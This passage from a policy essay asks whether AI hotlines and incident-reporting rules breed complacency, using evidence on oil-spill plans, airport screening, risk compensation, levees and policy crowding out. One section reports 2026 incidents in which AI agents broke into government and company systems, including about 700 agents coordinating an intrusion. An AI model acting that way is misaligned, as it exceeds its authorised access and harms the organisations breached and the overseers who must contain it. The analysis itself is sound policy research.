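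Some of the emergency plans dated from the early 1970s and were in place during both the careful and the careless years, so they can't explain the change by themselves, though they may have made it easier to ignore. Clarke's book doesn't settle the matter. Guillén points out that Clarke sometimes treats fantasy documents as having no effect on how an organization behaves, but elsewhere claims that they lower vigilance and weaken prevention. Critics of AI emergency institutions who cite Clarke need the second claim to be true. Guillén suspects it is, but wanted Clarke to support it better.

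The accident did end this fantasy. PWSRCAC's *How Alaskans reimagined oil spill prevention and response* recounts that two weeks later, Alaska's governor gave Alyeska 38 days to build a system that could handle a spill of that size, and threatened to shut the terminal if it failed. But the lesson doesn't seem to have spread far. In 2010, after a well belonging to BP, one of Alyeska's owners, blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke about why BP apparently had no plan for the worst case.

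### Airport screening, pandemic scores and unanswered calls

Officials can test whether a protective measure works before a disaster happens. In 2015 undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through airport checkpoints. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported from officials who knew the results that screeners failed 67 of the 70 tests. The department keeps the exact figures secret. Its inspector general, Roth (2016), described them to senators only as "troubling and disappointing".

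The testers knew the screeners' procedures in detail, so an ordinary attacker would probably have done worse. Screening may also deter some people from trying. But Roth (2015) told a House committee that the results were not unexpected, because earlier covert tests had also found serious weaknesses. A 2014 test found no improvement in the screening of checked bags since 2009, although the government had spent more than $550 million on that screening.

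This suggests the agency had become used to failing. In separate testimony, Roth (2015) warned that complacency could do great harm to its work. Yet the Secretary of Homeland Security summoned its leaders within 24 hours of the first findings, according to Roth, and *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (Schneier on Security, 2015) noted that the agency's acting head soon lost the post. None of this shows what passengers believed. If they did feel too safe, it was presumably about bombs on planes, the danger that screening is supposed to address. The AI objection depends on people relaxing about a danger that the institution isn't meant to address.

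The Global Health Security Index is a better example of reassurance. Two American research groups and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in October 2019, scoring 195 countries from 0 to 100 on readiness for epidemics. The United States ranked first with 83.5, then recorded more COVID-19 deaths than any other country, over a million by mid-2022. Several early studies found that countries with higher scores had more deaths, which made the index look useless or even misleading.

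Much of that pattern arose because high-scoring countries tend to be rich, with older populations and better records of causes of death. Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both age and record-keeping in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They used estimates of excess deaths, which include unrecorded COVID-19 deaths, and compared each country's toll with what its age structure would predict. Higher scores then went with lower mortality. However, the result didn't hold with two other sets of excess-death estimates, and some of the researchers had helped produce the index. It is probably fairest to conclude that preparedness helped somewhat and that the American score was a poor guide to what America would do.

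On February 26, 2020, four weeks after the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency, President Trump held up the Global Health Security Index's ranking at a White House briefing and told Americans that the risk to them was very low. The index's report had warned that no country was fully prepared. But Trump may have cited the ranking because it suited a message he had already chosen, in which case it helped him justify complacency but didn't cause it. To find out, researchers would need to know what officials would have done that month without the ranking.

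Military hotlines provide the most relevant evidence for the US–China AI channel because they involve the same two governments. The two countries have two publicly known crisis lines, a general one from 1998 and a military one from 2008. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) says that China has a history of ignoring such channels, including during the crisis over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. After an American fighter shot the balloon down, the US defense secretary asked for a call, but Beijing declined for political reasons that better equipment wouldn't have changed.

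Ruhl also gives a case in which the military line reportedly helped. In 2020 American officials learned that China's armed forces feared a surprise attack, and Mark Milley, the top US general, allegedly promised a Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack. Most such calls are secret, so nobody can work out a success rate from the public ones. The unanswered calls seem to have made Washington less complacent, since Ruhl names China's silence as part of the reason the Biden administration put more effort into crisis communications.

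### How AI's emergency bodies have performed

Incidents involving AI agents in 2026 were the first real test of the new reporting rules. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how slowly companies disclosed them. After discovering that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics service, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then sent an email to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

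It isn't clear that American law required anything faster. No federal law clearly obliges companies to report such incidents, and Fischer and Presta find that none so far has clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, but their laws use essentially the same definition, so the shorter deadline won't apply to incidents that fall outside it.

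The European system did more. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI may not have had to report the incident, because the AI Act's definition of a reportable incident arguably excludes a hack that causes no death, infrastructure failure, rights violation or serious damage. The Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Still, the AI Office read the report and demanded more, which is better than a purely symbolic body would do.

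These episodes show how poorly prepared companies and governments were to coordinate with each other. The agents were better at coordinating among themselves. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes about 700 of them organizing an intrusion over several days through a shared software cache. A report that arrived on the fifteenth day would have helped people learn from such an attack, but not stop it.

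Whoever receives an urgent report also needs to be able to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the September agreement on a US–China channel, argues that neither government has a body with both the expertise to assess an advanced model and the authority to act on its assessment. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing such models, but it depends on voluntary agreements with companies and can't block a release. The security agencies have more authority but less expertise. China has no evaluator with clear authority either. An earlier US–China dialogue on AI, which met in Geneva in May 2024, didn't continue after the American administration changed, mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff had run it.

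Suppose Beijing called Washington about an American AI agent in a Chinese power company's network. The person who answered would have to find one office that could work out what the agent was doing and another that could make its developer stop it. Officials could rehearse the call in an afternoon and learn whether they can find those offices. Neither government's one-sentence announcement of the channel mentions a rehearsal, and a broader review suggests that few countries are practising. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The review also found particularly evident gaps in emergency response, learning from past incidents, and cross-border exercises. Some governments may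 rehearse in secret, which a review of public documents would miss.

Exercises are useful only if somebody acts on the results. Alyeska held several, but Skinner and Reilly found that it made too little use of the critiques. According to one critique, Alyeska's coordinator needed to be at the site of a spill. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, the Coast Guard went to the site without the coordinator.

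So far there is little sign that AI's emergency bodies have made anyone relax. Fischer and Presta describe alarmed governments trying to close gaps in the rules, and companies that have begun to publish reports on their own incidents and let outsiders investigate. Similarly, visible failures in the airport tests and the unanswered military calls led to more effort. Complacency is more likely in quiet periods, such as the twelve years before the *Exxon Valdez* accident, when a protective measure exists and nothing has yet exposed its faults. AI has not had a quiet period since governments began building these institutions.

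### Testing for slow harms

All these faults concern how the institutions handle sudden incidents. They were never meant to handle slow harms, so successful exercises don't rebut the objection that they create false reassurance about those harms. Success might even strengthen the objection, since people have more reason to trust a hotline that works, and that trust could make them worry less about risks the hotline doesn't cover. An institution that fails in public is less likely to reassure people in this way.

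The World Internet Conference review recommends fast response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and sustained monitoring with early adjustment for those that accumulate, such as AI's effects on employment and education. Such monitoring could borrow from the airport tests. In the invented welfare agency, where an AI system drafts the rulings on disability appeals, an auditor could add a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue every year and count how many the caseworkers catch. If they caught nine in ten in the first year and two in ten by the fourth, Parliament would know that human review was becoming a formality while the agency still had experienced caseworkers to keep. None of the AI emergency institutions that governments have announced is responsible for running such tests.

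## Risk compensation and moral hazard

The shippers who stopped slowing for ice in Prince William Sound were less alert to danger, and they also increased it. If protective measures can cause that kind of change, an AI hotline might both reassure people and lead those who trust it to take more risks in running AI systems.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. A driver with antilock brakes, for example, might go faster in the rain because the car stops sooner and a crash seems less likely, even though a crash would hurt as much as before. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. If the same driver has full insurance, they might leave the car unlocked on a dark street because the insurer would replace it. Insurance doesn't make theft less likely, but it reduces the owner's loss.

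The two problems need different remedies. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, traces moral hazard to the fact that an insurer can't observe how careful its customers are. Insurers can limit it by making customers pay part of every loss. Overconfidence in the brakes calls for something else, such as letting drivers feel on a test track how far the car still slides. (In climate policy, "moral hazard" often means a different worry, that work on solar geoengineering, or reflecting sunlight back into space, will weaken support for cutting emissions.)

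### Peltzman's argument about car safety

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, stronger windshields and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without these devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced deaths.

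Drivers want other things besides safety, such as arriving sooner, enjoying the speed or getting home after drinking. Peltzman called this "driving intensity" and reasoned that drivers accept a higher chance of death to get more of it. A seat belt makes a crash at any given speed less deadly, so drivers give up less safety for the same intensity. People usually want more of something when they give up less to get it, so drivers will trade some of their new safety for speed. This is rational, and a driver can end up both safer and home earlier. But seat belts don't protect pedestrians, who now face faster cars.

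The theory doesn't predict how much safety drivers will trade away. To find out, Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972. He estimated from the years before the rules how many people would have died without them, and compared that with the actual deaths. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls giving the analysis to a research assistant, who "couldn't find any benefit". The devices seemed to have saved some people inside cars, but more pedestrians had died, and more crashes had damaged property.

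An example shows how large the drivers' response would have to be. Suppose that 1,000 people inside cars die each year, and a new device makes every crash 20 percent less likely to kill them. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from a book on traffic safety, relates the actual reduction in deaths to the one that engineers expect:

actual reduction = (1 + f) × expected reduction

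The number f describes how drivers respond. It is 0 if they drive exactly as before and −1 if they cancel the whole gain.

| Share of the gain that drivers offset | f | Rise in crashes | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 800 |
| Half | −0.5 | 12.5% | 900 |
| All | −1 | 25% | 1,000 |
| More than all | −1.5 | 37.5% | 1,100 |

If deaths rise in proportion to crashes, crashes would have to increase by 25 percent to cancel a 20 percent fall in deaths per crash.

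The table leaves out everyone outside the car. About 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died on American roads each year in the 1980s and 1990s, according to Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*. If the device came into use and crashes rose by 21 percent, roughly 1,060 fewer occupants would die, but 1,060 more pedestrians, cyclists and others would die. The total would still be 40,000, even though drivers would keep a little of their added safety. Peltzman reported this pattern. Pedestrian deaths are a good test for it because seat belts can't protect pedestrians. If more pedestrians die when drivers buckle up, careless driving is a likely reason.

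Traffic researchers have found responses across most of this range. Science Serving Society describes an experiment on private roads in which drivers judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Stronger acceleration gave them an extra half second, and they used 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, which puts f at about −0.7. Munich taxi drivers randomly assigned cars with antilock brakes had about as many crashes as those assigned cars without them, although the crashes the brakes seemed to lead to were milder than the ones they prevented.

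Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted ones, but the risk to each person crossing was still about twice as high. The paint apparently made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful.

### Seat-belt laws

Researchers argued for decades about whether Peltzman was right. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the original model with better data and found little or no compensation. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but much less than the safety gain from the devices. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found enough compensation to leave only a modest net benefit, though its estimates were imprecise.

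Part of the difficulty was that most of this work compared totals before and after a rule came in, while many other things were also changing. Cohen and Einav's 2003 paper improved on it by comparing the change in a state that had just passed a seat-belt law with changes elsewhere in the same year. This was possible because American states adopted these laws at different times, starting with New York in December 1984. The paper's data covered every state and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, and included how many people wore belts.

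People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, for instance in bad weather, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts save lives. A researcher who simply compared the two could mistake this for compensation. To avoid this, Cohen and Einav looked only at changes in belt use that the laws had produced. This works if the laws affect deaths only by getting people to wear belts, which would not be true if, say, states tended to crack down on drunk driving in the same year.

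Cohen and Einav estimated that each additional percentage point of seat belt use saved 136 lives a year. Laws that let police stop a car solely because someone wasn't wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points. Weaker laws, under which police could fine people only after stopping them for something else, raised it by about 11. Deaths among people outside cars did not change significantly. When Cohen and Einav repeated the methods of some earlier studies, they also found apparent risk compensation, but it disappeared once they corrected for drivers' reasons for buckling up.

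They estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, still well below the government's estimate of 5,536. Careless driving could in principle explain the gap, but it should then have killed more pedestrians too.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended them to 2019. States that went straight to the stronger kind of law had 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths, and most versions of the analysis again showed no rise in deaths outside cars. But when the researchers gave more weight to populous states, deaths outside cars rose in three of four versions after states upgraded a weak law to a strong one. The evidence rules out anything like full compensation across the country, though some drivers may well have become a little less careful.

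Even studies that found compensation after belt laws often imply that the laws saved lives overall. Vrolix summarizes a 1991 study by Evans and Graham in which belt laws cut occupant deaths by about 8 percent, while in states with weak enforcement pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7 percent and cyclist deaths by 14.3 percent. But far fewer people die outside cars than in them. With 35,000 occupant deaths and 5,000 others, the laws would have saved 2,800 occupants. Even if all deaths outside cars had risen by 14.3 percent, about 700 more people would have died.

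These results also count against risk homeostasis, a stronger theory developed by the psychologist Gerald Wilde, because drivers did not fully offset the safety gained from the belt laws. Wilde thought that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they are back at it, so no device can reduce deaths for long unless people also come to want less risk. His best-known example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths fell sharply, presumably because nervous drivers took care, and the accident rate was back to normal within about a year. This shows only that people adjust to a change in how dangerous driving feels, not that they always adjust fully.

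### Helmets, HIV prevention and masks

In health, the evidence for compensation is weaker still. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020) collected the latest systematic reviews on four protections that critics often say encourage recklessness: bicycle and ski helmets, circumcision to prevent HIV, drugs taken before exposure to prevent HIV, and the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. None of the reviews found good evidence of compensation, and people who had the HPV vaccine were less likely to have unprotected sex.

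The HIV drug trials are weaker evidence against risk compensation than they look. Across the trials, people on the drugs caught syphilis 1.08 times as often as the comparison groups, gonorrhea 1.07 times as often and chlamydia 0.97 times as often, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But some of the trials compared the drug with a placebo. If participants don't know which pill they are taking, both groups feel equally protected, so any extra risk-taking will appear in both and cancel out. A review of observational studies, in which people knew they were on the drug, did report compensation. Mantzari and colleagues attribute that to the greater risk of bias in such studies. They may be right, but the use of placebos could explain some of the difference between those studies and the trials.

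The largest body of recent research is on masks. Mantzari and colleagues found six randomized trials of masks that also measured hand hygiene, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents. Masks did not lead people to wash their hands less in any of the trials, and in two the mask groups reported washing more. However, the trials were not designed to detect risk compensation, and none measured how far apart people stood.

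Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 later papers and found that laboratory and field experiments gave different results. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask. But most of those experiments asked people to choose a distance from a figure on a screen or in virtual reality, where nobody could infect them. In five of six field experiments, people kept the same distance or a greater one. The field results deserve more weight because the participants faced a real virus and mostly didn't know they were being studied.

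Compensation looks most plausible for going out. Five of ten natural experiments found that people left home more when mask rules were in force, four found no change and one found that they stayed in more. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data to estimate that people under mask orders in the United States spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and made more visits to restaurants. The study couldn't determine whether this led to more infections or fewer, since people were going out more but wearing masks. Encouraging people to go out may also have been one purpose of the orders, if governments wanted customers to return to shops safely.

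Nobody has a single figure for how often compensation occurs. In road safety, *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* reports that most tests have found some compensation. In the health reviews it is mostly absent, apart from the mixed results on going out. Compensation that cancels the whole benefit is much rarer. Peltzman's original result is the most famous example, but it has not held up well. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* provides a more convincing one, reporting that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged, on average. Racing drivers win by using all the speed a safer car allows, so they have more reason to compensate than most commuters, who gain little from a slightly riskier trip.

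### Levees

Levees are probably the closest physical parallel to emergency institutions, because they show how protection can change what people build over decades. The geographer Gilbert White argued in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that flood losses depend on where people choose to settle as well as on the river. A levee that keeps out ordinary floods encourages people to build behind it, so when a flood does overtop the levee, it destroys far more than it would have before the levee was built.

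Suppose a town has 100 houses beside a river. An ordinary flood comes in one year out of ten and does $20,000 of damage to each house, and an extreme flood comes in one year out of 200 and does $300,000. The average cost per house is $2,000 a year from ordinary floods and $1,500 from extreme ones, or $350,000 a year for the town. A levee that stops only the ordinary floods cuts this to $150,000. If the town then grows to 200 houses, the average rises to $300,000, which is still less than before the levee, but an extreme flood now costs $60 million instead of $30 million. At 234 houses, the average is back to about $350,000 a year, and an extreme flood costs about $70 million.

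The new residents benefit from living behind the levee, just as drivers benefit from driving faster, and whether the levee was a mistake depends on how large those benefits are. It is also hard to show that a levee caused the development behind it, because governments tend to build levees where they expect a town to grow. A fair comparison would be to track development on similar stretches of floodplain with and without new levees, and to check that it had been growing at the same rate on both before the levees were built.

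Levees stop the frequent, minor floods that remind people a river is dangerous. AI emergency institutions such as hotlines don't prevent minor incidents, and reporting rules may make them more noticeable. A closer AI equivalent of a levee would be an automatic safeguard that quietly blocks nearly all of an agent's small mistakes. A hospital or power company might reasonably respond by giving the agent more work, and would then lose more on the rare day when the safeguard failed.

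### Who might take more risk because of a hotline

In a 2000 lecture, the injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund reviewed the evidence on risk compensation and argued that it is more likely under some conditions. Vrolix lists four: people must notice the safety measure, be affected by it, have a motive to take more risk, and be free to do so.

Ordinary users of AI barely meet the first two conditions. Few will know that a US–China channel exists, and it doesn't help someone deciding whether to let a chatbot manage their savings.

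Developers have a motive to take more risk, since they compete to release products first, and they have wide freedom over how they test and deploy their systems. They certainly notice reporting rules, but a hotline probably doesn't affect their choices. An engineer deciding whether to give an agent access to a live network considers whether the agent will misbehave and whether the company can stop it, and a telephone line between Washington and Beijing changes neither. A company counting on emergency contacts to limit the damage would also presumably use them quickly, which OpenAI did not do after the Medicare intrusion.

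Risk compensation also depends on the kind of protection. Vrolix cites several studies in which drivers compensated more for devices that help prevent a crash, such as antilock brakes, than for those that reduce injuries, such as airbags. Drivers can feel the effect of improved brakes every day, but they feel an airbag only in a crash. A hotline is more like an airbag, because officials use it after something has gone wrong. The Formula One study is a reason not to rely too much on this comparison, since the drivers responded more strongly when their cars made crashes more survivable. But they presumably had a good idea of their chances in a crash, while no AI company could say how much a hotline improves its chances in an emergency.

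Safety measures can also make people more careful in other ways. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers who chose their own safety target and then also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. The researchers think this happened because the drivers felt they had a choice. AI companies sign the European Union's code of practice voluntarily, so they might respond similarly. But signing is also a convenient way to show that they comply with the law, so they may not feel they had much choice.

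Governments meet Hedlund's conditions best. They know about hotlines because they negotiate them, and a hotline directly protects them from a rival's misunderstanding. Rivalry gives them a motive to take more risk, and their security agencies often have much freedom to do so. If officials were confident that a call could explain an accident, they might let an AI agent built for cyberattacks operate closer to another country's power grid. For now, American officials have good reason to doubt that a call would work, because Beijing has declined calls on its existing lines. They would have less reason for doubt if a channel worked well for ten years.

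### A hotline pays for no losses

One reply to the moral hazard version of the objection is that a hotline doesn't insure developers against losses. If a developer's agent damages a hospital, the developer faces the same lawsuits and lost customers whether or not somebody called the hotline. Reporting rules probably make incidents more expensive for developers, because a report can start an investigation, as OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in did.

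The reply is weaker for emergency bodies that do more than pass on messages. Suppose a government keeps a team that shuts down runaway agents and repairs the damage they cause. If taxpayers fund the team, they bear part of the loss, and developers have a little less reason to prevent it. Governments could fix most of this by billing the developer, much as insurers make customers bear part of each loss.

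The reply also leaves out losses that aren't financial. Fortune (2023) reported, after the Chinese balloon crisis, that China's leaders see hotlines as a way for Americans to talk their way out of the repercussions of a provocation. This is a moral hazard argument in which the possible loss is retaliation. If the call succeeds, the other country absorbs the harm without retaliating, and a government that expects this may be less careful.

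This concern has some merit, but an AI hotline is meant to prevent retaliation for a real accident. The problem arises when a government passes off a deliberate or reckless act as an accident. Negotiators could make that harder by requiring evidence after the call and by treating a third similar "accident" differently from the first. The question of what should happen when one side fails to report already appears in the Chinese commentary on the November talks, and the talks could also cover repeated accidents caused by carelessness.

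### Why slow harms fit this mechanism poorly

Both mechanisms predict more risk-taking where the protection applies. A driver with better brakes goes faster, and a government with a hotline might take more risks with AI agents that could cause an international incident. But the objection is about dangers the hotline doesn't cover. A minister who lets an AI system take over disability appeals isn't taking more risk in an area the hotline made safer, since a call to Beijing couldn't help the claimants.

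One experiment suggests that feeling protected can affect unrelated choices. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had people wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks on a laboratory task in which a helmet couldn't protect them, although they thought they were wearing it only to hold the equipment. Gamble and Walker explain this by proposing that the helmet unconsciously reminded people of safety. This is weak evidence about how a parliament will treat the gradual loss of human influence, because psychologists have often failed to replicate unconscious effects of this kind, and a helmet on one's own head is a much more immediate cue than a diplomatic agreement. The mask studies don't show an effect on unrelated risks either, because standing closer and going out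 more both expose people to the virus that the mask is meant to stop.

Risk compensation could more plausibly worsen slow harms by speeding up deployment. If a hotline made governments or companies more willing to deploy AI agents quickly, the extra agents would replace more workers and officials as well as cause more incidents. The hotline would give some protection against the incidents but none against the replacement. People who lose influence would be like the pedestrians in Peltzman's argument, who face more danger when drivers speed up but aren't protected by the drivers' safety devices. This could happen even if everyone understood what the hotline doesn't cover, so better publicity wouldn't prevent it.

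But the hotline would first have to speed up deployment, and only governments come close to meeting the conditions for that. Most of the AI that replaces clerks, teachers and caseworkers is unrelated to the military and intelligence uses in which a hotline might make a government bolder. Companies and agencies adopt it to save money or improve a service, and would have the same reasons to adopt it without a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

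## Whether a small measure weakens support for a larger one

A hotline could set back work on slow harms even if nobody took more risks because of it. Suppose a legislature is considering a law that requires welfare agencies to keep enough trained caseworkers to decide hard appeals without AI. The law would cost money and annoy the agencies. If the government has just opened an AI hotline, some legislators may feel they have already done something about AI and vote against the law.

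Crowding out happens when the presence of one measure lowers support or effort for another. Two other reactions look similar. People may sensibly want less of the larger measure because the small one actually solves part of the problem, or they may dislike approving two policies at once, whatever the policies are about. Researchers can check for that dislike by offering a small measure for an unrelated problem and seeing whether support for the larger one still falls.

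### A green default and a carbon tax

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) ran six experiments on whether a small climate measure weakens support for a larger one. The small measure was a nudge, a policy that steers people without forbidding or taxing anything. Under this nudge, electricity companies would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless the households opted out. The larger measure was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon.

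In the first experiment, 201 Americans read about both policies, rated how effective and how painful each would be, and then imagined that they were policymakers. Half could introduce the tax or do nothing. The other half could choose the tax, the green default, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70 percent in the first group and 55 percent in the second, even though the second group could choose both policies.

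In later experiments (3A, 3B and 4), people instead decided on the policies one after the other, so the comparison is between those who decided on the larger policy first and those who decided on the default first.

| Experiment | Larger policy | Support without the default, or before it | Support with the default, or after it | Significant fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% | Yes |
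| 1B, costs played down | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% | No |
| 1B, costs spelled out | Carbon tax | 46% | 38% | No |
| 2, green default | Carbon tax | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| 2, pension default | Carbon tax | 44% | 44% | No |
| 3A | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| 3A | Larger Social Security | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| 3B, policy-school alumni | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| 3B, policy-school alumni | Larger Social Security | 64% | 54% | No |
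| 4 | Carbon tax | 70% | 60% | No |

The pension row shows that people weren't simply averse to approving two policies, since offering to enrol workers automatically in a pension plan didn't change support for the carbon tax. An objection to having two policies for the same problem doesn't explain the results either, because the tax should then have reduced support for the green default too. In 3A, about 87 percent supported the green default when they had already decided on the tax, and 84 percent when they hadn't. The default for Social Security was also a pension plan, and there too only the more expensive policy lost support.

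The alumni had studied at Carnegie Mellon University's school of public policy, and more than half of the 641 who took part had held a job that influenced policy. Their support for the tax fell by about as much as other people's. The drop for Social Security narrowly missed statistical significance in the whole group but was significant among those with policy experience. This is the best evidence that knowledgeable people are susceptible too, although only about one in seven of those who received the invitation completed the survey.

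The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When Experiment 2 repeated the version of Experiment 1B that spelled out the tax's costs, support fell by 19 points instead of 8. Experiment 1A had only about 100 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a fall of around 19 points or more, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The average effect across all the carbon-tax results is 0.30 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to moderate. All the decisions were hypothetical.

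Experiment 4 tested two remedies. Some people learned, before deciding, that green defaults affect only some households and that home electricity causes a small part of emissions. Their support for the tax was 72 percent, compared with 60 percent among people who considered the default first without this information. Support for the default was only slightly lower, at 79 percent instead of 82. Telling people that the government could use the tax's revenue to cut other taxes worked equally well.

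These remedies suggest that support falls both because people overrate the small measure and because they want to avoid the cost of the large one. Participants generally thought, wrongly, that the default was at least as effective as the tax. But people who knew that the tax was more effective also became less willing to choose it once the default was available. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein think the default gave people false hope that they could solve the problem cheaply.

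### The feeling of having done enough

A person's own efforts may have a similar effect. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity, and Seth Werfel, a political scientist then at Stanford, surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan. Half of them received a checklist on which to tick the energy-saving things they did. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) reports that this half were about 13 percent less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

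Werfel's explanation, perceived progress, is that the checklist reminded people how much they were already doing, so they saw less need for the government to make them do more. About 200 people who had not seen the checklist later received one, and those who ticked the most boxes turned most sharply against government action. Nobody assigned them to tick more boxes, though, so they may have differed from the others in other ways. A list with a single, very easy action had no effect, which also fits the explanation.

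One result fits this explanation badly. People who only ticked a box to agree that recycling was important were 15 percent less likely to support the tax, even though agreeing with a statement saves no electricity.

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed a related idea, single-action bias, in which people facing a risk take one step against it and then stop, even when further steps would help. The early evidence came from farmers in the American Midwest. Those who worried about climate change tended to have changed how they farmed, changed how they priced their crops or come to favour government action, but seldom more than one of these. That pattern could be a bias, but farmers may also have been able to afford only one step, or the first step may have helped enough that a second was not worth the cost. Experiment 3A counts against a general version of the bias, since approving or rejecting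 a carbon tax did not reduce people's later support for the green default.

Later studies of crowding out disagree. In New Zealand, 1,846 owners of small rural properties took a survey, and some of them first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, reading this lowered support for climate policy in agriculture. It was less likely to lower support for biodiversity policy, which matches the finding that a pension default doesn't lower support for a carbon tax.

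*Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) found, in two experiments with 1,800 participants, that people who had learned about policies aimed at individual behaviour, such as awareness campaigns, held individuals more responsible for solving the problem. They were also more likely to give money to an organization that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform. The comparison group had learned about taxes and mandates, so some of the difference could come from the taxes drawing attention to government rather than from the campaigns drawing it away.

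Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* and didn't find it. In the first experiment, 303 people in Iran and 308 students in Australia rated ten climate policies. Some saw eight lifestyle changes and two government policies, others saw the reverse, and others saw five of each. The second experiment, with 624 Australians, was a tougher test because one group saw only lifestyle changes, another saw only government policies, and a third took a science quiz. What people saw made no significant difference to their support for government policies or to how necessary they thought those policies were. With roughly 100 to 200 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a small effect. Participants also rated the policies without having to choose among them.

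The evidence is mixed on whether the cost of the larger policy also matters. In *Moderating spillover* (2021), Sparkman, Attari and Weber found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy. One condition for a reduction was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals rather than industry. But spelling out the tax's costs in experiment 1B did not make the green default reduce support any further.

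### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is a closer comparison to a diplomatic hotline than household recycling is, because it might serve as an emergency measure against a harm that builds up slowly. The best-known proposal, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, could cool the planet quickly, but the carbon dioxide would remain in the air and continue to acidify the oceans. Critics fear that even discussing geoengineering will weaken support for cutting emissions.

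*Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi, Maki and colleagues, 2019) tested how different descriptions of geoengineering affected Americans' support for cutting emissions. People who read that geoengineering was a major solution worried less about climate change and were less supportive of cutting emissions, as the critics would expect. But describing it as disastrous also lowered support, by making geoengineering seem riskier. Describing it as a partial solution was the least likely to lower support.

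Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015) found the opposite in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*. They gave 658 Germans €10 each and let them spend any part of it on carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. On average, people bought 4.0 offsets after reading about climate change, 4.2 after reading an extra passage about it, and 4.6 after also reading about the stratospheric particles.

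The unadjusted differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The effect of reading about geoengineering, about 0.8 more offsets bought, became significant only after Merk and colleagues adjusted for other factors, such as how morally obliged people felt to help. They asked about these factors after people had read the texts, so the adjustment could bias the result if the texts changed the answers. The study is better evidence that reading about geoengineering didn't reduce purchases much than that it increased them.

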